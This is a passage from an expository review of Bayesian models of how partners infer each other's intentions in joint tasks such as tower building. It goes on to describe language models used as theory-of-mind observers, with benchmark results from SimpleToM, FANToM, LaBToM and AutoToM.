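P(A|SR) fails in the same way as P(A|I, O) when the assumed intention is wrong. If the agent has misunderstood and wants the alternating tower, X, the observer still expects red with probability 0.9, although the correct value is 0.2. By Pezzulo's definition, a pattern that only one partner has in mind isn't part of the shared representation, but the observer can't check this directly and has to rely on what they think is shared.

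It is safer to treat an agreement as strong evidence than as a fact, because an observer who is certain of the agreement has to dismiss every blue brick as a slip. Suppose the observer instead gives probability 0.95 to the agent wanting R, as agreed, and 0.05 to it wanting X. The probability of red is then 0.865, only slightly lower than before. If the agent takes a blue brick, the probability that it wants R falls to 0.70, and the observer has reason to ask what it wants.

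Shared beliefs, by contrast, can be false and still give good predictions. If both partners wrongly think the red bricks are in the left-hand box, the observer will correctly predict that the agent opens it, even though the mistake hinders their work on the tower. The prediction fails if only the observer holds the false belief.

Partners can get a shared representation from past experience, their situation or an explicit agreement. Otherwise, they have to build one during the task by inferring each other's intentions from their actions. Predicting actions from a shared representation, P(A|SR), was supposed to avoid this laborious inference, so partners save effort only if they can reuse the result on later turns.

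### A model with two levels

Dindo and Chella describe how a robot could build a shared representation in this way. In the upper level of their model, the network for each possible tower specifies which intention usually follows which, what action an intention leads to, and how that action changes the context, such as the supply of bricks. The lower level is the particle filter for recognising movements.

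On each turn, the model selects the tower with the highest P(acts so far|tower) × P(tower), then uses that tower to set the priors for recognising the partner's next movement.

(The paper prints the first factor as the probability of the tower given the acts, but the text describes a likelihood, which is the probability of the acts given the tower.)

Suppose the tower could be all red, all blue, or alternate between red and blue, starting with red, and the partner places the right colour 90% of the time. The partner places a red brick and then a blue one.

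| Tower | Before the first brick | After red | After red and blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All red | 0.500 | 0.608 | 0.147 |
| All blue | 0.200 | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| Alternating | 0.300 | 0.365 | 0.794 |

After the first brick, the model selects the all-red tower and assigns probability 0.9 to another red brick. Averaging over the three towers would give only 0.586, so the model is overconfident at this point. After the blue brick, the model corrects this by switching to the alternating tower.

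When it is the robot's turn, it predicts the next intention in the same way and carries it out. The model uses one network for both partners and doesn't distinguish who performed an action. This keeps the model simple, but the robot then counts its own bricks as evidence of which tower its partner wants. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the all-red tower and 0.4 to an alternating tower that needs blue next, so it places a red brick. If it treats this brick as its partner's, the probability of the all-red tower rises to 0.93, although the robot has learned nothing about what its partner wants. The partner's reaction would be evidence, since somebody who wanted blue there would probably object.

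Dindo and Chella also suggest that partners can skip some of these steps when they are confident of the task. They can watch the tower and go back to simulating each other's movements only when something goes wrong.

### The Tower Game

Pezzulo and Dindo tested a model of this kind in the Tower Game, in which only the human partner knew the pattern. They report that the computer could use the human's actions as cues to the pattern and choose bricks that fitted it. The human participants helped by signalling, which means changing one's actions to make them easier to understand, and they took the computer's uncertainty into account. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, add that the partner who knew the goal stopped signalling when the other's uncertainty fell.

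This timing suggests that people signal because they think their partner needs it. But a partner's uncertainty usually falls as the tower grows, so tiredness could also explain a decline in signalling. Changing the pattern halfway through would separate the two explanations, because participants tracking their partner's uncertainty should start signalling again and tired ones should not.

### When to signal, and what

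Pezzulo proposes that an agent should communicate when it expects its partner's prediction from the shared representation to be wrong. In the three-tower example, an agent who wants the alternating tower should signal after the first red brick, when the observer expects another red one. After the blue brick, the observer correctly expects red, so the agent doesn't need to signal. Placing an unexpected brick, such as a blue one on what looked like a red tower, also works as a signal because it changes what the observer expects without further effort.

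Pezzulo proposes choosing what to communicate by how much it reduces the partner's uncertainty about the task. After the first red brick, the observer's uncertainty about the pattern is 1.11 bits. It falls to 0.91 bits if the agent reveals that the next brick is blue and the observer treats this like seeing the brick placed, and to zero if the agent reveals that the colours alternate. He adds that partners shouldn't share everything they believe or intend, because sharing information takes effort even when it doesn't improve the other's predictions.

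Signalling through movement takes extra effort, and McEllin (2022) distinguishes the physical effort of moving less efficiently from the mental effort of keeping the partner's knowledge in mind. In their formal theory, Pezzulo and colleagues treat the choice of how much to signal as a trade-off between making the movement easy to recognise and keeping it close to the ordinary movement. The agent simulates how its partner would recognise the movement and chooses how much to exaggerate it accordingly. They measure the distance from the ordinary movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

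Suppose the agent's hand usually passes 10 cm from the edge of the table when reaching for a red brick and 12 cm when reaching for a blue one, with a standard deviation of 2 cm in each case. If the two colours are equally likely and the observer sees the hand at 10 cm, the probability of red is 0.62. If the agent exaggerates the reach and passes at 8 cm, the probability rises to 0.82, and at 6 cm it is 0.92. If the spread of the movements stays the same, the divergence from the usual reach is 0.5 for an exaggeration of 2 cm and 2 for one of 4 cm. The second 2 cm therefore adds three times as much divergence as the first but raises the probability of red by only about half as much. Whether the agent should exaggerate by the larger amount depends on how serious a misunderstanding would be.

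Pezzulo and colleagues tested the theory on simulated reaches to the left and right that overlapped at the start. Signalling changed the movements most in this early part, and a simulated observer recognised the exaggerated reaches sooner. They also applied the theory to data from an experiment in which two people had to grasp a bottle-like object at the same time, either both at the top or both at the bottom. When only one of them knew which, that person raised their hand higher than usual on the way to the top and lowered it on the way to the bottom. The model reproduced these movements closely, especially when the amount of signalling could vary during the reach. But the researchers fitted this amount to the data and did not explain what determines it. The good fit therefore shows that the theory can describe such movements, but it does not show that people weigh costs and benefits in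 this way.

In simulations with three targets, the best exaggeration for a reach also depended on which other target the observer might have in mind. An agent who misjudges this may stop signalling too early. Signalling makes the observer's task easier partly by shifting computation to the agent, who has to simulate the observer's inference for each possible amount of exaggeration to find the best signal. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the brain could do this.

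Partners can also help each other without sending a message. In *Making oneself predictable*, Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues (2011) report that pairs without continuous information about each other coordinated their key presses more easily when their timing was less variable. In terms of the chain, steadier behaviour narrows P(O|A), so the observer's predictions improve even if the agent has no fact to convey. Steadying one's behaviour also takes less thought than tailoring a signal to what the partner knows.

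### Conventions that narrow the search

Besides the agreements two partners make for one task, whole communities share habits and norms. According to the mindshaping hypothesis, developed mainly by the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, practices such as teaching, imitation and the enforcement of norms make people more alike, and this similarity makes mindreading fast enough to be useful. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) examines this claim using the proofs that goal inference is NP-hard in general.

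They translate each supposed effect of mindshaping into a limit on the observer's problem. Rituals may reduce the number of actions an observer has to interpret. Imitation and teaching may reduce the number of actions available to people, and may also clarify which goal an action serves. Habits and cultural codes may reduce the number of goals people pursue at once. Only some combinations of these limits guarantee that a fast method exists.

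| What conventions limit | Is goal inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions, available actions and number of goals | No |
| Observed actions, available actions and options for each goal | No |
| Number of goals and options for each goal | Yes |
| Ambiguity and options for each goal | Yes |

The tower illustrates the difference between the number of goals and the number of options for each goal. If the colour of each brick counts as a separate goal, a tower of five bricks has five goals, and the options for each are the available colours. Two colours allow 32 patterns, while 20 allow 3.2 million. A convention that towers are always five bricks high is therefore little help if builders can use any colour they like.

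Both tractable combinations limit the options for each goal, and Zeppi and Blokpoel know of no mindshaping practice that does this. They call such a limit necessary, which is slightly stronger than what they prove. The proofs rule out a fast method when conventions limit everything in the table except the options and the ambiguity, but they do not settle whether one exists when conventions limit the ambiguity and not the options. The earlier objection that a puzzle with exactly one solution can still be hard to solve also applies to the guarantee for low ambiguity.

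Their analysis also shows that two people can share all their possible intentions and still find each other hard to read, because the shared set may be enormous. An agreement about a particular task may help more, since a rule like "red and blue only, and always alternating" leaves very few options. Zeppi and Blokpoel don't consider such agreements, which could limit the possible intentions for as long as the task lasts. But partners who can't talk have to infer the pattern before they can benefit from it.

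### Splitting a task instead of watching a partner

In *Strategic Task Decomposition in Joint Action*, Gordon, Knoblich and Pezzulo (2023) studied when people think such an agreement is worth forming. They recruited 24 pairs for an online game in which both players moved around the same grid and collected coloured gems. Each trial had an exact target, such as six red gems and two blue ones, and a 30-second limit. The players could see each other's positions but could not talk.

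In half the trials, a counter showed how many gems of each colour the pair had collected. In the other half, a grey counter showed only the total, so players had to watch their partner to avoid taking one blue gem too many. If one player collected only red gems and the other only blue, neither had to watch the other closely. Twelve pairs began with the coloured counter and twelve with the grey one, and they switched after 40 trials.

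The table averages over trials with equal and unequal numbers of the two colours. The middle column gives the average share of a player's gems that were of the player's more frequent colour.

| Order of counters | Gems in preferred colour, first half / second half | Successful trials, first half / second half |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured, then grey | 77% / 90% | 78% / 80% |
| Grey, then coloured | 88% / 85% | 72% / 89% |

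Pairs split the colours more when it was harder to watch each other. Those who began with the grey counter mostly kept the split when they no longer needed it, even though it was often unfair. For example, on trials that needed three times as many red gems as blue ones, the player who collected red had to collect most of the gems. Pairs who split the colours more also succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.41 for the coloured counter and 0.48 for the grey one.

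The 77% is only slightly above the 75% that two players would average if they ignored colour and collected four gems each towards a target of six red and two blue. The difference between the groups is therefore better evidence of a strategy than any single figure. The correlations could also arise because pairs who were better at the game were better both at finding the strategy and at meeting the target.

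The experiment recorded what the players collected but not what they expected their partners to collect, so players who kept to one colour may have relied on P(A|SR) or may just have got used to their own colour. Gordon and colleagues describe how relying on an agreement could go wrong. If the player responsible for red picks up a nearby blue gem to save time, the other player, confident in the usual split, may collect one more blue gem and spoil the trial.

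*Representing relations between individual contributions* proposes that people don't need a joint plan when they already know exactly what they have to do, because they can plan their own action alone. A joint plan should help when they have to work out their contribution from their partner's. In the alternating tower, for instance, the colours have to alternate, so someone who has just seen their partner place a red brick knows to place a blue one.

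When partners haven't agreed who does what, they can infer each other's roles as they go. Gordon and colleagues describe Bayesian Delegation, a model by Wu and colleagues (2021) for a joint cooking task. In this model, an agent infers which part of the task each partner is working on, then decides whether to help or do something else. In the tower game, one part might be fetching bricks from a cupboard and another stacking them. An observer who sees the partner walk towards the cupboard can start stacking, or help with the fetching if the box of bricks is too heavy for one person. This is inverse planning applied to the division of labour, so it also assumes that the partner acts sensibly.

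### Partners who adapt to each other

All the inferences so far assume that the agent already has an intention, but two partners may both start without a preference and settle on a goal together. Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive inference*, model this with two agents who have to press the same button, either red or blue. Their model uses active inference, a framework in which an agent chooses actions partly to reduce its own uncertainty. As the agents interact, their behaviour and their beliefs about the joint goal align. In simulations, the model reproduced some features of human joint actions, both those with a leader and a follower and those with no leader.

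Without a leader, both agents can become confident about the goal even though neither had any information at the start. One may drift slightly towards red, the other may take this as a sign that red is the goal and follow, and the first may then take the second's movement as confirmation. This does no harm in the button task, because either colour will do as long as both choose it. If only one pattern is right, as in the Tower Game, the same process could lead both partners to the wrong tower.

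Partners can also coordinate without sharing a goal. *Computational joint action* (De Vicariis, Chackochan and colleagues, 2024) models players who know their own aims but not their partner's. Each player uses a Kalman filter to predict the partner's next action from earlier ones, then chooses the action that is best for themselves given that prediction. Suppose a player expects the partner's hand to pass at 10 cm and sees it pass at 14 cm. If the player's uncertainty about the prediction and the noise in what they see have the same variance, the new estimate is 12 cm. If the noise has three times the variance, the new estimate is 11 cm. The full model also accounts for how erratic the player thinks the partner is.

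The model was applied to an experiment in which two people, physically connected by a device, reached for the same final target. Each had to pass through a different point on the way while keeping the force between them small. The model captured how their performance changed over repeated trials. It estimates actions directly and has no variable for the partner's intention, so some kinds of coordination may not require inferring intentions.

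De Vicariis and colleagues also simulated a version of the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Different ways of representing the partner led to different stable outcomes. The textbook version of the game shows how this can happen. If half of a stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3, a player should hunt the stag only if the probability that the partner will do so is above 0.75. Two players who both start with an estimate of 0.7 will hunt hares, see each other doing so, and lower their estimates. If they both start at 0.8, they will catch the stag and raise their estimates.

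## Language models as observers

For almost every Bayesian observer so far, researchers had to list the agent's possible goals and beliefs and specify how probable each action was under them. A large language model, a system trained to predict text, could take over much of this work because it can work from an ordinary description of what the agent did. Researchers have used language models as observers in two ways. They either describe the scene and ask the language model directly what the agent thinks or will do, or they use it to supply parts of a Bayesian model, such as candidate beliefs, likelihoods or translations of sentences into logic, and then do the inference as an explicit calculation.

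### From a belief to the action that follows

A language model that answers directly may be right about what somebody believes but wrong about what they will therefore do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measured the two separately with two-sentence stories. In one story, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the checkout. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

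Language models generated 3,600 such stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid in every respect. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "believes", so a model has to infer that shoppers can't look inside a closed can. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 21 models, including GPT-5, which a later revision of the paper added.

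| Model | Does the person know? | What will they do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored only 15.3% on the last question, which means it was making a systematic mistake. It seems to have made the same mistake as the observer who assumed that everybody in the kitchen knew where the apple was. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her with it. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that the neighbour would keep away because helping to carry the box would be dangerous.

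These answers are inconsistent as probabilities. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.95 probability that the neighbour doesn't know about the snake. The observer also expects a neighbour who doesn't know to offer help with probability 0.9, and one who knows to offer help with probability 0.05. Weighting these two cases by their probabilities gives an overall probability of about 0.86 that the neighbour offers help.

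Gu and colleagues then repeated the behaviour question with the model's own answer about awareness included in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling the models to think step by step raised accuracy less, to 62.8% and 77.2%. So the models could mostly predict what an unaware person would do, but often failed to account for the lack of awareness unless the prompt mentioned it. The reminder may also have helped by indicating that awareness was relevant.

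The judgement question is harder to interpret because "reasonable" could mean sensible given what Mary knew or sensible given all the facts. Buying mouldy crisps is reasonable only in the first sense. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the intended answer 84.1% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 42.2% of the time.

Newer models have not improved steadily on these questions. GPT-5 did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at predicting behaviour, and o1 scored 58.8%, well below its preview version. Accuracy also varied between settings. In stories about healthcare products, models predicted behaviour nearly as well as awareness. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models more alert to such topics.

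### Keeping track of who knows what

Models from 2026 are much better than those from 2023 at tracking what people in a conversation know, but they still make mistakes. A post on the forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports a new run of FANToM, a 2023 benchmark. In its conversations, people join and leave, so some of them miss information. A model reads the whole conversation and answers several kinds of question about what the participants know and believe.

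The strictest score gives credit for a scenario only if every answer about it is correct. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. In the new run, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 60. The graduate students who took the original test scored 87.5.

Counting a scenario as correct only if every answer is right makes small differences in accuracy look large. If a scenario had five questions and mistakes were independent, a model would need to answer about 92% of questions correctly to score 67.4, and a person about 97% to score 87.5. But the models' mistakes were uneven across question types. The models were better at choosing from given answers than at listing everyone who knew something, whereas people did about equally well on both.

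In one conversation, before Nathaniel arrives, Josue describes volunteering in Ecuador. Opus 4.8 wrongly treated Nathaniel as having heard about it. GPT-5.5 made the opposite kind of mistake in another conversation. It would not infer a change in what people believed without an explicit statement, even though one of them had heard a remark that made the change clear.

The new run used 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets, and a small language model graded the answers in place of the original scoring rules. Its scores are therefore only roughly comparable with the 2023 scores, including the students'.

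### Scoring an instruction with GPT-3

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of the second design, and uses a language model for only one task. It adapts the game of gems, keys and doors for a human player and a robot assistant. The human gives the robot an instruction at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?", and an outside observer has to infer which of four gems the team wants.

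For each gem, the model computes a joint plan and picks out the actions the human would need to ask the robot for. GPT-3, with seven examples in its prompt, then estimates how probable the human's exact words are as a request for those actions. This gives

P(goal|instruction, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(instruction|plan) × Π P(action|plan)

where the plan is the team's plan for that goal and Π means the product over all the actions of both players.

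In the scenario with the blue door, the yellow and blue gems are closer to that door, the red gem is closer to a red door, and the human can reach the green gem without help. If all four gems were equally likely beforehand, and the instruction is 50 times as probable under the plan for yellow or blue as under the plan for red or green, then yellow and blue each have a probability of 0.49 after the instruction. The observer then has to use the players' movements to distinguish between those two.

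The researchers compared the model's judgements with those of about 60 people who received the instructions and 60 who did not. The correlation was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without them. Both the people and the model settled on the goal sooner with the instructions. GPT-3 alone explains little of the high correlation, since the planner did nearly as well using only the actions. The model also treats the human and the robot as one mind with one plan, which would give the human no reason to speak. The researchers accept this simplification because it avoids reasoning about nested beliefs.

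### Evaluating statements about belief

People also make claims about what others think, such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty", and an observer can check these claims against behaviour. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents LaBToM, a model that checks such claims about a player searching boxes for keys.

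A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, translates the sentence into a formal notation whose grammar restricts the model's output. In this notation, the player "believes" a statement if they give it a probability of at least 0.75, and thinks it "might" be true if they give it at least 0.20. They "know" a statement if they believe it and it is true. Separately, a Bayesian theory of mind model uses the player's actions to infer their goal, their beliefs and the contents of the boxes.

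LaBToM then compares how probable the player's behaviour is if the sentence is true (L₁) and if it is false (L₀):

rating = L₁ / (L₁ + L₀)

This is the posterior of an observer who starts with a prior of 0.5 that the sentence is true, so a sentence with no evidence either way stays at 0.5.

Suppose a key is in one of three equally distant boxes. LaBToM represents a belief by dividing three equal shares of probability among the possibilities, which gives ten possible beliefs here. Suppose all ten are equally likely and the player first opens the box they think is most likely to hold the key, choosing at random in a tie. A player who believes the key is in box 1, with all three shares on it, would always open that box first. The other nine beliefs lead to the same choice with an average probability of 0.26. If the player opens box 1 first, the sentence "The player believed the key was in box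 1" therefore gets 1/(1 + 0.26) = 0.79.

The weaker sentence "The player thought the key might be in box 1" requires only one share on that box. A player with no share on box 1 would never open it first, so this sentence gets a rating of 1. The stronger sentence's ordinary posterior is only 0.3, because one of the ten beliefs fits it. LaBToM assumes that people rate the evidence for a sentence and ignore how unlikely the sentence was to begin with.

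To test LaBToM, the researchers had one group of people watch animations of the game and write sentences about the player's beliefs. They selected 100 sentences about current beliefs and 100 about initial beliefs for 198 other people to rate. LaBToM's ratings correlated at 0.76 with the average human ratings. The best version of GPT-4o reached 0.52, even though its prompt included an image, a detailed account of the player's movements, and human ratings of the four other sentences for the same scenario. It often gave high ratings to sentences that people thought unlikely.

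The correlation fell to 0.10 for a version of LaBToM in which the player always knows where the keys are, and to 0.40 for one in which the player can't plan to fetch a key first. Ying and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the human ratings, which gave LaBToM an advantage over GPT-4o, but they report that the main findings hold even with parameters chosen to make LaBToM do badly.

Llama got 91% of its translations right with the notation, but only 42% when it had to write out the underlying probability comparisons. With correct translations for every sentence, LaBToM's correlation rose to 0.81.

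### Letting the language model build the Bayesian model

In both of these studies, researchers decided in advance which hidden variables the model would contain. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate this step as well. Their method, which uses GPT-4o, answers a question about a story as follows:

1. GPT-4o identifies the agent the question is about and lists the states, actions and utterances in the story in order.
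2. It proposes the hidden variables it needs to answer the question, starting with the last moment in the story. These can include the agent's goal, belief and observation, and, for nested beliefs, another agent's mind.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable, and AutoToM discards the very unlikely ones.
4. GPT-4o estimates each conditional probability separately, such as the probability of the action given a particular belief and goal.
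5. AutoToM multiplies these estimates and sums over the variables that the question doesn't ask about, which gives a posterior for each possible answer.

In the fourth step, GPT-4o has to predict an action from a stated belief. This is similar to the task it did well on in SimpleToM when the prompt included the reminder.

To decide whether to enlarge the model, AutoToM calculates

U = −H − 0.02 × number of hidden variables

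where H is the entropy of the answer, here in natural logarithms. If U is at least −0.693, AutoToM accepts the answer. Otherwise it tries each missing variable and adds the one that raises U most. When no further variable helps, it includes the previous moment in the story and repeats the process.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she believes the roses are fresh. It starts with her observation and belief as hidden variables and gives "fresh" a probability of 0.50. U is then −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which is too low for it to stop. Adding her goal and taking her action into account raises the probability to 0.97 and U to −0.195, so AutoToM stops.

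U measures confidence in an answer, not whether the answer is right. With three hidden variables and two possible answers, AutoToM stops once either answer has a probability of about 0.67. In the kitchen example, a model without a belief variable would assign probability 1 to the agent who opened the drawer wanting biscuits. AutoToM would accept this answer without evaluating the possibility that the agent was mistaken about the apple.

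Errors in the estimated probabilities can also change the answer. If GPT-4o estimated a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1 that an agent who watched the move was mistaken, the apple would become more likely than the biscuits.

The table compares the percentage of correct answers from AutoToM with those from GPT-4o answering directly.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
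| ToMi | Beliefs about objects that somebody has moved | 77.0 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | Beliefs and actions in everyday stories | 82.4 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | Goals and beliefs of a person searching a home | 44.0 | 75.5 |
| MuMA-ToM | Beliefs and goals of people interacting, and beliefs about each other's goals | 63.6 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM | Nested beliefs | 50.0 | 72.5 |
| Average | | 63.4 | 80.9 |

AutoToM's advantage over GPT-4o was largest on questions that required the longest inferences. On MuMA-ToM, AutoToM scored 88.3% and GPT-4o 85.3% at inferring a belief, but 79.0% and 48.3% at inferring what one person thinks another wants. On Hi-ToM, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.5% on questions about an object's actual location to 25.0% on questions about the most deeply nested beliefs, while AutoToM's fell from 95.0% to 55.0%.

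AutoToM made about 30 calls to GPT-4o per question, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation. In the later conference version, Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM also outperformed large reasoning models, which do extra computation of their own before answering. They also report that AutoToM's confidence resembles people's.

Choosing the variables automatically was only slightly less accurate than specifying the models by hand, which averaged 82.7%. Considering every moment in each story lowered the average to 78.0% and nearly doubled the amount of text GPT-4o had to process. With correct probabilities, more evidence should not make an observer less accurate on average. Zhang and colleagues think the extra moments added distracting information, and errors in GPT-4o's estimates may also have accumulated over the longer calculation.

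### What the stories give away

Most of these tests state the agent's actions in words, so the model doesn't have to identify them from observations. Given "he opens the stove", for example, P(A|O) is already close to 1, and the model only has to infer the goal or belief. Some stories also describe the character's mental state. In the one about Kavya, the monkey comes in "unbeknownst to her", which nearly answers the question. MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM include video, but in Zhang and colleagues' comparison every method received the same text description, which combined the contents of the video and the written story.

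*Pragmatic Embodied Spoken Instruction Following in Human-Robot Collaboration with Theory of Mind* (2024) starts from images and speech. A model that handles both images and text turns them into a symbolic description of the scene and the person's actions, and a probabilistic module then compares possible goals. The researchers tested this on a real robot that helped people and had to cope with unclear speech.

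Models can also score higher because their training data included similar tests. Psychologists have published stories about moved objects and misleading containers since the 1980s, so the training data probably includes many versions. Gu and colleagues found that several models judged behaviour better in stories about containers than in most other settings, and suggest this may be because the stories resemble a classic test. FANToM has been public since 2023, so exposure to it could account for some of the improvement in later models.

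A correct answer can also come from a much simpler rule than inverse planning. In one MMToM-QA question, Mark wants some salmon, has looked in the stove and four cupboards, and is about to open the microwave. AutoToM assigns a probability of 0.998 to Mark believing the salmon is in the microwave. A model using only the rule that people expect to find what they want in the next place they open would also answer correctly. A better test would include a version in which Mark already has the salmon in his hand and wants to heat it. AutoToM records the probabilities it combines, so a reader can check the calculation, but not how GPT-4o arrived at each estimate.

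A wrong answer can be just as hard to interpret. In one FANToM conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in later, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she wasn't there when he described it. The model answered that he believes she does know, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.
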